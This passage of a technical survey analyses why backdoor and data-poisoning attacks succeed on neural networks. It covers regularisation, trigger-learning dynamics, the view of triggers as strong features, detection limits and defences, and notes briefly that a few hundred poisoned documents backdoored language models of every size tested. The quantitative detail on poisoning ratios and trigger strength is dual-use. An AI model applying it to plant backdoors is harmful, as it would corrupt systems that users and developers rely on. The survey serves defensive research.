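One poisoned image was enough to backdoor the kernel model but had almost no effect on the network. The kernel in the table was computed from the weights of a trained network. When the researchers used the infinite-width kernel instead, an attack with ten images that worked well on that kernel controlled the real network's output on only 23.1% of triggered inputs. This weakens their explanation somewhat, because they compared the shape of the Laplace kernel with that of the infinite-width kernel, which describes the trained network less well than the kernel computed from its weights. The result also suggests that a network's vulnerability depends partly on the features it learns, which the infinite-width limit leaves out.

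An argument based on a local kernel probably underestimates how far a poisoned example's influence reaches in a network, while the neural tangent kernel overestimates the effect a single example can have.

### Limiting the weights

Regularisation, which penalises or limits large weights, narrows the choice among the functions that a model can represent. Manoj and Blum prove a result about linear classifiers trained under such a limit. In their setting, γ is the widest margin that separates the clean classes, and the trigger's length is at most γ. The learner must score every example at least 1 on the correct side, using a weight vector of length at most 1/γ, the minimum length needed for the clean data.

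An input and its triggered copy have opposite labels, so the trigger alone must change the score by at least 2. This requires a weight vector of length at least 2/γ, twice the limit. The learner therefore cannot fit a training set with enough poisoned examples, even if the trigger lies in an unused dimension.

This result guarantees that the poison leaves some training error. It does not guarantee that the best classifier within the limit ignores the trigger.

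Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, measured how the penalty affects the backdoor itself. They gave the poisoned examples a weight β and trained the model to minimise

loss on clean examples + β · loss on poisoned examples + λ · penalty on the weights.

At β = 0 the poisoned examples have no effect on training, and at β = 1 they count as much as any others. The learning curve plots the loss on triggered test inputs, measured against the attacker's label, as β rises from 0 to 1. A steep drop at the start means the model learns the backdoor easily.

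For models with a single best solution, influence functions give the slope at β = 0 without retraining. This slope is the estimated shift in the parameters times the gradient of the loss on triggered inputs. Cinà and colleagues multiply the arctangent of the slope by −2/π, so that 0 means the model does not begin to learn the backdoor and values near 1 mean it learns very fast.

The linear model from the discussion of faint triggers shows how the penalty works. It has a weight w along an unused direction, a trigger of length s, and the objective βρ(1 − ws)² + λw². At β = 1 it achieves a share ρs²/(ρs² + λ) of the change the attacker wants, and the attack succeeds once that share reaches roughly half. The unscaled slope is −2ρs²/λ. By the same reasoning, a class feature of length 1 that appears in all the data reaches a share of 1/(1 + λ). The table uses a trigger of length 1 and a poisoning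 ratio of 5%.

| Penalty λ | Rescaled slope | Share of the backdoor learned | Share of the class feature learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 98% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 83% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 33% | 91% |
| 1 | 0.06 | 5% | 50% |

At λ = 0.1 the model learns most of the class feature but too little of the backdoor for the attack to work. The penalty suppresses features with little support in the data, and a trigger in 5% of the examples has a twentieth of the support of a class feature. A stronger trigger makes up for this, and at three times the length the model learns 82% of the backdoor under the same penalty.

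### What the learning curves show

Cinà and colleagues tested linear support vector machines, logistic regression, ridge classifiers and support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel. They trained each model to separate two classes, using 1,500 images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 or Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The MNIST models took raw pixels as input, and the others took features from a pretrained network. They tried 10 penalty values for each linear model and 50 combinations of penalty and kernel width for the Gaussian one, at poisoning ratios of 1%, 10% and 20%.

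The curves fell faster with weaker regularisation, a narrower kernel, more poisoned examples, or a larger or more visible trigger. The linear models' weights also grew as the models learned the backdoor, consistent with Manoj and Blum's argument that fitting the poison takes larger weights. In flexible classifiers, but not in strongly regularised ones, many of the training images that most influenced a test prediction contained the trigger.

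Some settings gave high clean accuracy and a weak backdoor. For the Gaussian kernel, these settings combined a strong penalty with a wide kernel. (One sentence in the paper places them among the weakly regularised linear classifiers, but this contradicts its other results and is probably a mistake.) There were fewer such settings when the trigger was larger or more visible, as expected from the linear calculation.

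Cinà and colleagues still describe a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and advise designers to regularise as much as they can while accepting a small loss of accuracy. With two classes and 1,500 images, the clean task may need only a simple rule, so it may tolerate stronger regularisation than a harder task would.

They also fine-tuned two pretrained networks on all ten Imagenette classes, for 10 or 50 passes over the data. They used fewer passes as regularisation and a smaller network to reduce complexity.

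| Network | Passes | Clean accuracy | Attack success at 5% poisoning | Attack success at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 95.9% | 41.6% | 88.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 50 | 97.4% | 52.6% | 88.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 97.8% | 72.0% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 98.8% | 80.7% | 95.1% |

(The clean accuracies are for 5% poisoning, and those for 15% differ by at most half a percentage point.)

None of these settings combines high clean accuracy with a negligible backdoor. At the lower ratio, training for less time lowered attack success by about 10 percentage points and accuracy by 1 to 1.5 points. At the higher ratio, it made almost no difference. Switching to the smaller network lowered attack success more, but the two networks differ in design and pretrained features as well as size.

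The slope was not useful for comparing the networks. Estimated by giving the poison a weight of 0.01, it was above 0.995 in all eight cases, although attack success ranged from 42% to 95%. Without the rescaling, the loss on triggered inputs for the ResNet-18 with 10 passes and 5% poisoning fell by about 1.4 at a weight of 0.01 and by about 6.5 at full weight. Counting each poisoned example as a hundredth of a clean one therefore produced about a fifth of the full-weight drop in loss.

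Granziol's later work casts more doubt on whether regularisation can protect a deep network without reducing its accuracy. He proves that, in kernel regression, penalising input gradients always reduces the model's ability to fit its training data. Consistent with this, the penalty always lowered test accuracy in his 110-layer networks. When he combined the penalty with standard data augmentation (random crops and flips), the attacker had to poison a larger share of the data, although augmentation alone was not an effective defence. Training for 450 epochs instead of 90 recovered some accuracy but also made the backdoor stronger.

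### How filters learn the trigger

Li and Liu's analysis of a small convolutional network shows what the model learns and in what order. In each image, one patch holds one of K class features, whose sign gives the class, another holds strong noise, and the rest are faint background. The trigger replaces one of the background patches. The network multiplies every patch by each filter's weight vector, passes the responses through a fixed function, and adds up the results. The function is cubic for small responses and linear for large ones.

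The cubic part produces a race. Let g be a filter's response to the trigger, ‖v‖ the trigger's length and ρ the poisoning ratio. Early in training, g grows at a rate proportional to ρ‖v‖²g², so it stays near its small starting value g₀ for a long time and then shoots up at a time proportional to 1/(ρ‖v‖²g₀). Since g₀ is itself proportional to ‖v‖, this gives the learning time proportional to 1/(ρ‖v‖³) mentioned earlier. The response to each class feature follows the same law, but each one appears in only a share 1/K of the images. For class features of length 1, the ratio of the two times is

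time to learn the trigger / time to learn the class features = (1−ρ) / (ρK‖v‖³).

With 20 class features and a poisoning ratio of 1%, a trigger of the same length as the class features takes about five times as much time to learn as they do, and a trigger 1.7 times their length takes about the same time. With 100 class features, the trigger does not need to be longer, because each class feature is as rare as the trigger. Varied clean data therefore make the attack easier if every poisoned image carries the same trigger.

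The network must also respond more strongly to the trigger than to the original class feature once it has learned both. A poisoned image still contains the class feature, which favours the original label, so the network can fit the poisoned label only if the trigger has the larger effect. As the response to the class feature grows, the loss on poisoned images rises, and training strengthens the response to the trigger. Correctly labelled images would not force the network to make the trigger outweigh the class feature, which agrees with Turner and colleagues' finding that a standard trigger on such images hardly worked.

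Li and Liu prove that the attack succeeds, with clean accuracy intact, under these conditions:

- The trigger and the class features are all at right angles to one another.
- Poisoned images are a small share of the data, but ρK‖v‖² is much larger than 1.
- The trigger is no longer than the typical noise, so an unpoisoned network ignores it.
- The training set is large compared with the number of class features, but the patches have far more dimensions than there are training images.

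These conditions are sufficient, but an attack may succeed without them. Under the last condition, the number of filters grows only with the logarithm of the patch dimension, so the problem is overparameterised because of the patch dimension.

They trained a small convolutional network to separate zeros from fives on MNIST and a ResNet-18 to separate airplanes from birds on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 at a poisoning ratio of 5%, the loss on poisoned images fell faster than the loss on clean ones in the first five passes through the training data, as expected from the race between them. They also varied the training set size and the poisoning ratio, and report that larger training sets need a smaller ratio. Their MNIST results for BadNets show a simpler pattern when arranged by the number of poisoned images.

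| Poisoned images | 2,000 training images | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.8% | 1.0% | – | 7.0% |
| 120 | 1.1% | 85.8% | 84.3% | – |
| 160 | 3.0% | 96.3% | – | 98.9% |

The attack began to work at roughly 100 poisoned images regardless of the amount of clean data, except with the smallest training set. The theory predicts this when the number of passes is fixed, because the number of training steps then grows with the data. The smallest set had the fewest steps, which may be why it needed about 200 poisoned images to reach 69%.

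Trigger strength had a threshold too. With 6,000 MNIST images and a ratio of 10%, a patch blended in at a quarter of full strength controlled under 1% of triggered inputs, while one at half strength controlled 99%. A response that stays flat and then rises sharply would produce such a jump. The experiments did not test the role of K, which is hard to vary or even count in real photographs.

### Does overparameterisation cause the vulnerability?

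In Manoj and Blum's theory, a model needs some excess capacity to learn a backdoor without losing clean accuracy, but the excess is relative to the data. A linear classifier in 1,000 dimensions has no spare capacity if the clean data span all of them and plenty if they span only 100. The theory therefore supports a weaker claim than the common one that backdoors arise because models are overparameterised, with more parameters than they need to fit their training data.

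Several results count against overparameterisation as the cause. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* shows that a single quadratic neuron still learns the backdoor with unlimited training data, where parameters cannot outnumber examples. Letting a network's features change, without enlarging the network, also allowed weaker triggers to work. Both of the two kernels could fit any labels, but one was far more vulnerable. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models of every size tested.

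The best evidence that greater capacity makes backdoors easier to learn is that a ResNet-50 learned the backdoor more readily than a ResNet-18. Peinemann and colleagues' proof that one poisoned example can backdoor a ReLU network also assumes very wide layers, but their result for linear models does not.

Overparameterisation therefore seems to make backdoors possible more than it causes them. An overparameterised model can fit the attacker's labels while still fitting the clean ones. How training examples influence its predictions on other inputs, how freely it can learn features and how long it trains determine whether it associates the attacker's labels with the trigger or memorises them image by image. Network size may still have a small effect if larger networks fit rare patterns in fewer steps.

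A direct test would train networks of increasing width on the same data, for the same number of steps and with features equally free to change, and measure how many poisoned examples each needs to learn the backdoor. If width matters only because it lets a network fit both the clean and the poisoned labels, that number should stop falling once the network is wide enough to do so.

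## The trigger as the strongest feature in the data

If a network associates the trigger with the attacker's label, instead of memorising the label image by image, then training on poisoned examples must change its predictions on other triggered images. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) base their account on this effect in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They treat the trigger as a feature of the data, like fur or wheels, and reject the usual view of poisoned examples as outliers in otherwise clean data. In their account, an attack is effective when its trigger is an unusually strong feature. They propose this as an assumption for finding poisoned examples, but it also implies an explanation of why attacks work.

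### Why a trigger can pass for a natural feature

Statistical methods for removing outliers assume that the clean data follow a known type of distribution, such as a Gaussian. Nobody has a comparable description of natural images. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without one, nothing in a training set distinguishes a trigger from a natural feature, so a patch that appears with the label "bird" looks like just another feature of birds, as a beak does.

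In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They left the labels alone, so every doctored picture was still correctly labelled. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed the model's prediction towards "cat". A rule that flagged the doctored pictures would presumably also flag genuine photographs of cats in hats.

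Some triggers need no attacker at all. Adding a tennis ball to a picture makes an ordinary ImageNet classifier more likely to answer "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 picture makes "deer" more likely. Other work points the same way:

- *What Do Deep Nets Learn?* (2021) recovered class-specific patterns from networks trained on clean data and found that they already worked as triggers.
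- *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found such patterns for three networks. They also worked on other architectures trained on the same data, which suggests that the data are an important cause.
- *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) located objects that already appear alongside the labelled ones in sets such as ImageNet, and turned them into triggers by relabelling.

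The argument is weaker for attacks that change labels. If a picture of a truck is labelled "bird", a classifier trained on trusted data would detect the mismatch. But this check assumes that trusted data exist and that honest labels match what the pictures show. This supports Khaddaj and colleagues' more general point that every defence assumes something about the data or the attack.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a formal version. Their detector sees the whole training set, knows the clean distribution exactly, and must decide whether the set contains poison. If the number of possible examples is infinite, then for every detector there is some clean distribution and some backdoor on which it does no better than a coin toss. For a finite number M of possible examples, the training set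 must have at least roughly

√(β · M · ln(1/(2α)))

examples, where α is the allowed error probability and β limits how much the clean and backdoored distributions may overlap. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, this comes to 10³⁶⁹⁷ examples for images of CIFAR-10's size.

The square root comes from the birthday problem. Suppose clean data are spread evenly over all M possible images, and poisoned data evenly over a hidden fraction β of them, say a thousandth. Both look like lists of unrelated images until an image repeats, which takes about √(βM) draws from the poisoned data.

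The theorem covers the worst case and does not require the backdoor to work. It even covers a trigger that marks a hidden random thousandth of all images, from which no network could learn anything useful. A trigger that controls a network has to be learnable, and Khaddaj and colleagues use this extra structure. The theorem also rules nothing out when β is zero. If the trigger moves data to where clean data never fall, anyone who knows the clean distribution can spot it. The case in which Wang and colleagues' theory guarantees success for the faintest triggers is therefore also the easiest to detect in principle.

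### How to measure a feature's strength

A feature φ is any property that an input either has or lacks, such as containing cat ears or containing the trigger. Its support is the set of training examples that have the property.

To measure strength, Khaddaj and colleagues imagine training many models on random subsets of the training set. Let g_φ(k) be the average margin on an example that has the feature, over models that saw exactly k examples with the feature and did not see this one. The margin is the score of the example's own label minus the highest score of any other label, and for a poisoned example its own label is the attacker's. The strength is

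s_φ(k) = g_φ(k+1) − g_φ(k),

the gain from one more training example with the feature. Because the tested example is always left out, a model that memorised the attacker's labels one by one would give the trigger a strength of about zero.

The assumption is that at k = αp the trigger is stronger, by some margin δ, than any other feature that appears in the same number of examples. Here p is the number of poisoned examples and α is the share of the data in each random subset.

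As an illustration, they put a small red square on a random 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, relabelled them, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. The margin on poisoned images rose steadily with the number of poisoned images in the subset, while the margin on clean images did not change. The unchanged clean margin is direct evidence for Xian and colleagues' claim that added data barely affect predictions on the original data, but only over a narrow range, because a random half contains about 250 of the 500 poisoned images and almost every model was trained on between 215 and 285.

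The argument for the assumption is that the attack succeeds. The margin on triggered inputs is low without poisoned examples and high with all of them, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. This does not show that the margin rises steeply at αp, and in one experiment it did not.

### What the detection experiments found

The poisoned images are unknown, so Khaddaj and colleagues look for a group of images that strongly support one another. For each image they fit a datamodel, a linear formula that predicts the margin on that image from which training examples were present, giving each training example a weight. A feature's strength is approximately the average weight that the examples that contain it have on one another, minus the average weight that all other examples have on them. A greedy search looks for groups that make this difference large, and each image is scored by how often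 it appears in such a group.

They tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10 with a small residual network. Each trigger was either a fixed corner pattern or a set of three small patterns. In the table, the "known" column uses the trigger's strength measured with knowledge of which images carried it, and the "blind" column uses only the search. Both columns give the AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, so 50% is chance. The last column gives attack success after they removed the 10% of images with the highest blind scores (20% in the second row) and retrained.

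| Attack | Poisoning ratio | Attack success | AUROC, known | AUROC, blind | Attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled | 1.5% | 87.9% | 99.9% | 94.3% | 0.8% |
| Relabelled | 5% | 96.4% | 60.9% | 92.3% | 1.4% |
| Relabelled | 1.5% | 50.5% | 98.0% | 74.4% | 1.2% |
| Relabelled | 5% | 99.2% | 97.7% | 80.2% | 2.3% |
| Clean-label, distorted | 1.5% | 15.7% | 99.9% | 93.4% | 0.9% |
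| Clean-label, distorted | 5% | 58.6% | 99.9% | 93.2% | 0.8% |
| Clean-label, undistorted | 5% | 26.1% | 97.0% | 91.1% | 3.6% |
| Clean-label, undistorted | 10% | 50.6% | 98.3% | 95.5% | 3.4% |

The second row is the important failure. The attack controlled 96% of triggered inputs, but its measured strength was close to zero. A random half of the data still contained about 1,250 poisoned images, and by then one more made no difference. When the researchers used random 30% subsets, which contain about 750, the strength rose and the AUROC jumped from 60.9% to 99.3%. (The blind score in that row uses the smaller subsets.)

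The fifth row shows the reverse, a weak attack whose poisoned images were almost perfectly identifiable. Strength is the slope of a curve, but attack success depends on the curve's height. A successful attack can have low strength where its curve has flattened, and a weak attack can have high strength where its curve is still rising, so the slope at one arbitrary point cannot rank attacks.

The "known" column shows that poisoned images affect one another more than they affect clean images, but it does not compare the trigger with other features, as the assumption does. The blind search is a closer test of the assumption, since it would have found a stronger natural feature instead of the trigger. Its scores of 74% and 80% in two rows may reflect competition from natural features.

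Removing the flagged images stopped all eight attacks but lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. The researchers also tested a defence that assumes instead that poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones. It cut attack success below 0.8% in the first six rows and lost less than one point of accuracy, though it did worse in the last two. Because this defence also worked in most cases, the results do not single out the strongest-feature assumption.

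Under the very demanding conditions of the accompanying theorem, the search's objective picks out exactly the poisoned images. Any set of 750 distinct images counts as the support of some feature. Swapping one of the 750 poisoned images for a clean one gives a set only about 0.3% weaker, so the trigger's lead δ cannot be larger than that. To detect so small a lead, the datamodels would have to be accurate to well under a thousandth of the trigger's strength. Khaddaj and colleagues note that one could allow only "valid" features, but deciding which features are valid again requires knowledge about the data.

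*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) supports the idea that poisoned examples drive triggered predictions. It poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, with a different trigger for each class, and tried to trace each triggered prediction back to the training images responsible. Its best method retrieved the poisoned images of the right class almost perfectly.

An effective attack with low strength at every subset size would count against the account. So would an effective attack whose trigger is weaker than some natural feature with the same support. Khaddaj and colleagues respond to the second case that the natural feature would then make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to prefer the planted one. That is reasonable for a defence, but it means that such a case could never refute the assumption. None of the eight attacks used a natural-looking trigger like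 the hat, where we would expect the closest competition from natural features.

### Where strength and distance disagree

In distance-based theories such as that of Wang and colleagues, an attack succeeds because triggered inputs lie apart from clean inputs with other labels. In the feature account, it succeeds because the trigger reliably predicts the attacker's label and the network learns to use it.

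For an ideal learner these are nearly the same condition. Suppose the trigger is a yes-or-no feature that also occurs naturally in a share c of clean images from the other classes. At a poisoning ratio ρ, the share of non-target images with the feature that carry the attacker's label is about

ρ / (ρ + (1−ρ)c).

At a poisoning ratio of 1%, poisoned images make up 91% of the training images that contain the trigger feature if 0.1% of clean images also contain it, 50% if 1% do, and 9% if 10% do. A trigger that resembles a common clean feature fails under both the statistical and adaptability explanations, because clean images already occupy the region where triggered images land.

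The simplified rule for Gaussian data considers only variance, so it can wrongly predict that a backdoor will succeed. Suppose 2% of clean images have the feature used as the trigger. The standard deviation of all clean images along that feature is then 0.14 times the trigger's length, so the trigger is about seven standard deviations long. If the data were Gaussian and the poisoning ratio were 1%, the ideal learner would give the attacker's label to 99.8% of triggered inputs. But clean images with the feature outnumber poisoned ones two to one, so the ideal learner ignores the trigger. The rule fails because it treats a rare cluster of clean images as the tail of a bell curve. Wang and colleagues' general bound avoids this mistake because it depends on tail probability and is vacuous here.

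Clean-label attacks also distinguish the explanations. Almost no training data lies near a triggered image from another class, so data density does not determine its label. A learner that relies on distance alone would often assign the image to its original class. The hat experiment shows that a network can instead apply the association between hat and cat to pictures of other things.

Predicting the label reliably is not enough for a trigger to succeed either. In the last row of the table, the attack poisons 10% of CIFAR-10, which is all 5,000 training images of the target class. The trigger appears on no other training images, so it predicts the label perfectly, but the attack succeeded only half the time. Relabelling half as many images gave success rates of 96% and 99%. This fits Turner and colleagues' explanation of why clean-label attacks with undistorted images are weak.

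Greater distance can also stop helping. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, attack success at a fixed test strength peaks and then falls as the distance grows. This resembles the saturation in the second row of the table, but the cause is the length of the trigger rather than the number of poisoned images.

### Smoother predictions around triggered inputs

Three years before Khaddaj and colleagues, the researchers behind *Backdoor Smoothing* had reached a similar conclusion about triggers from a different measurement. A common view at the time was that poisoned images sit close to their original class, so the network's decisions around them should be jagged. They measured this by making at least 250 noisy copies of an input and recording which classes the network predicted. Their measure is the entropy of those predictions,

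W = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of copies that the network assigns to class k. W is zero if every copy gets the same class, and 0.69 if the copies split evenly between two classes.

The experiments used a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The main experiments poisoned 15% of the training data with a small pattern in the lower right corner. Noise rarely changed the prediction for an image with the learned trigger. It often changed predictions for clean images, and just as often for images with a pattern that was not in the training data.

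More successful attacks tended to give smoother predictions, which have a lower W. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between W and backdoor accuracy was −0.77 across 17 networks. On Fashion-MNIST, it was −0.58 across 79 combinations of network and target class, in an attack that mapped every class to the next one.

Some of this correlation follows from the definitions. If a trigger works only half the time, many triggered images lie near a decision boundary, and noise will flip their predicted labels. On CIFAR-10, the researchers stopped training early, at about 60% clean accuracy, to avoid overfitting. This leaves many clean images near a boundary, which may also make the contrast larger than usual.

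The researchers used Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches for a small pattern that sends every input to one class, and found such patterns in clean networks as well as poisoned ones. The patterns in clean networks worked on 100% of the images and produced the same smoothness, although the networks had never trained on them. The researchers concluded that nobody can reliably tell whether such a pattern came from an attacker without knowing the true trigger. A smooth region therefore shows that the network relies on a strong feature, but not where the feature came from.

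### Separation inside the network

Theories stated in input space must account for the fact that a network's output depends on its internal representations. According to *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, networks trained on poisoned data tend to represent poisoned and clean examples in visibly different ways, and a family of defences relies on this difference. The paper also finds that attacks can succeed without it.

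This is consistent with the distance-based theories, which allow triggered trucks to lie close to genuine birds as long as they differ from clean trucks. A successful backdoor guarantees that difference. If a network classifies 95% of triggered trucks and 1% of clean trucks as "bird", the two groups' representations at the input to its final layer can overlap by at most 6%.

Separation is also easier to achieve in input space than in any layer. A layer computes its representation from the input, so it can merge distinct groups but cannot separate identical ones, and the overlap in input space is never larger than the overlap inside the network. The finding is therefore compatible with input-space theories, but their main condition also holds for many attacks that fail. Wang and colleagues' MNIST attack at 0.1% poisoning, for example, had no overlap in input space and still failed on most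 triggered inputs.

Wang and colleagues allow the input X to be a network's features instead of raw pixels. This works if the features come from a network trained on other data. If they come from the poisoned network, they depend on the same examples that the theory treats as independent draws from a fixed distribution, so the theorems no longer apply as stated. Their plot of how four attacks change each dimension of the data does not solve this problem, because it shows the attacks' effect on the data, not what the network learned from them.

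In language models, how easily poisoned examples can be found can depend on the space in which they are compared. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) fine-tuned models on about 5,000 instructions, 5% of them poisoned, and tried to identify the training examples that caused a triggered response. Clean and poisoned examples were very similar, and methods that compare gradients did poorly. A method based on the model's internal representations found the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision.

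Feature strength does not depend on the choice of space, because it measures what training does to predictions. But it only describes the result and does not explain why the trigger was easy to learn. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models per attack to measure it. Li and Liu's analysis of a small convolutional network comes closest to predicting strength in advance, from the trigger's length and how often it appears compared with the class features.
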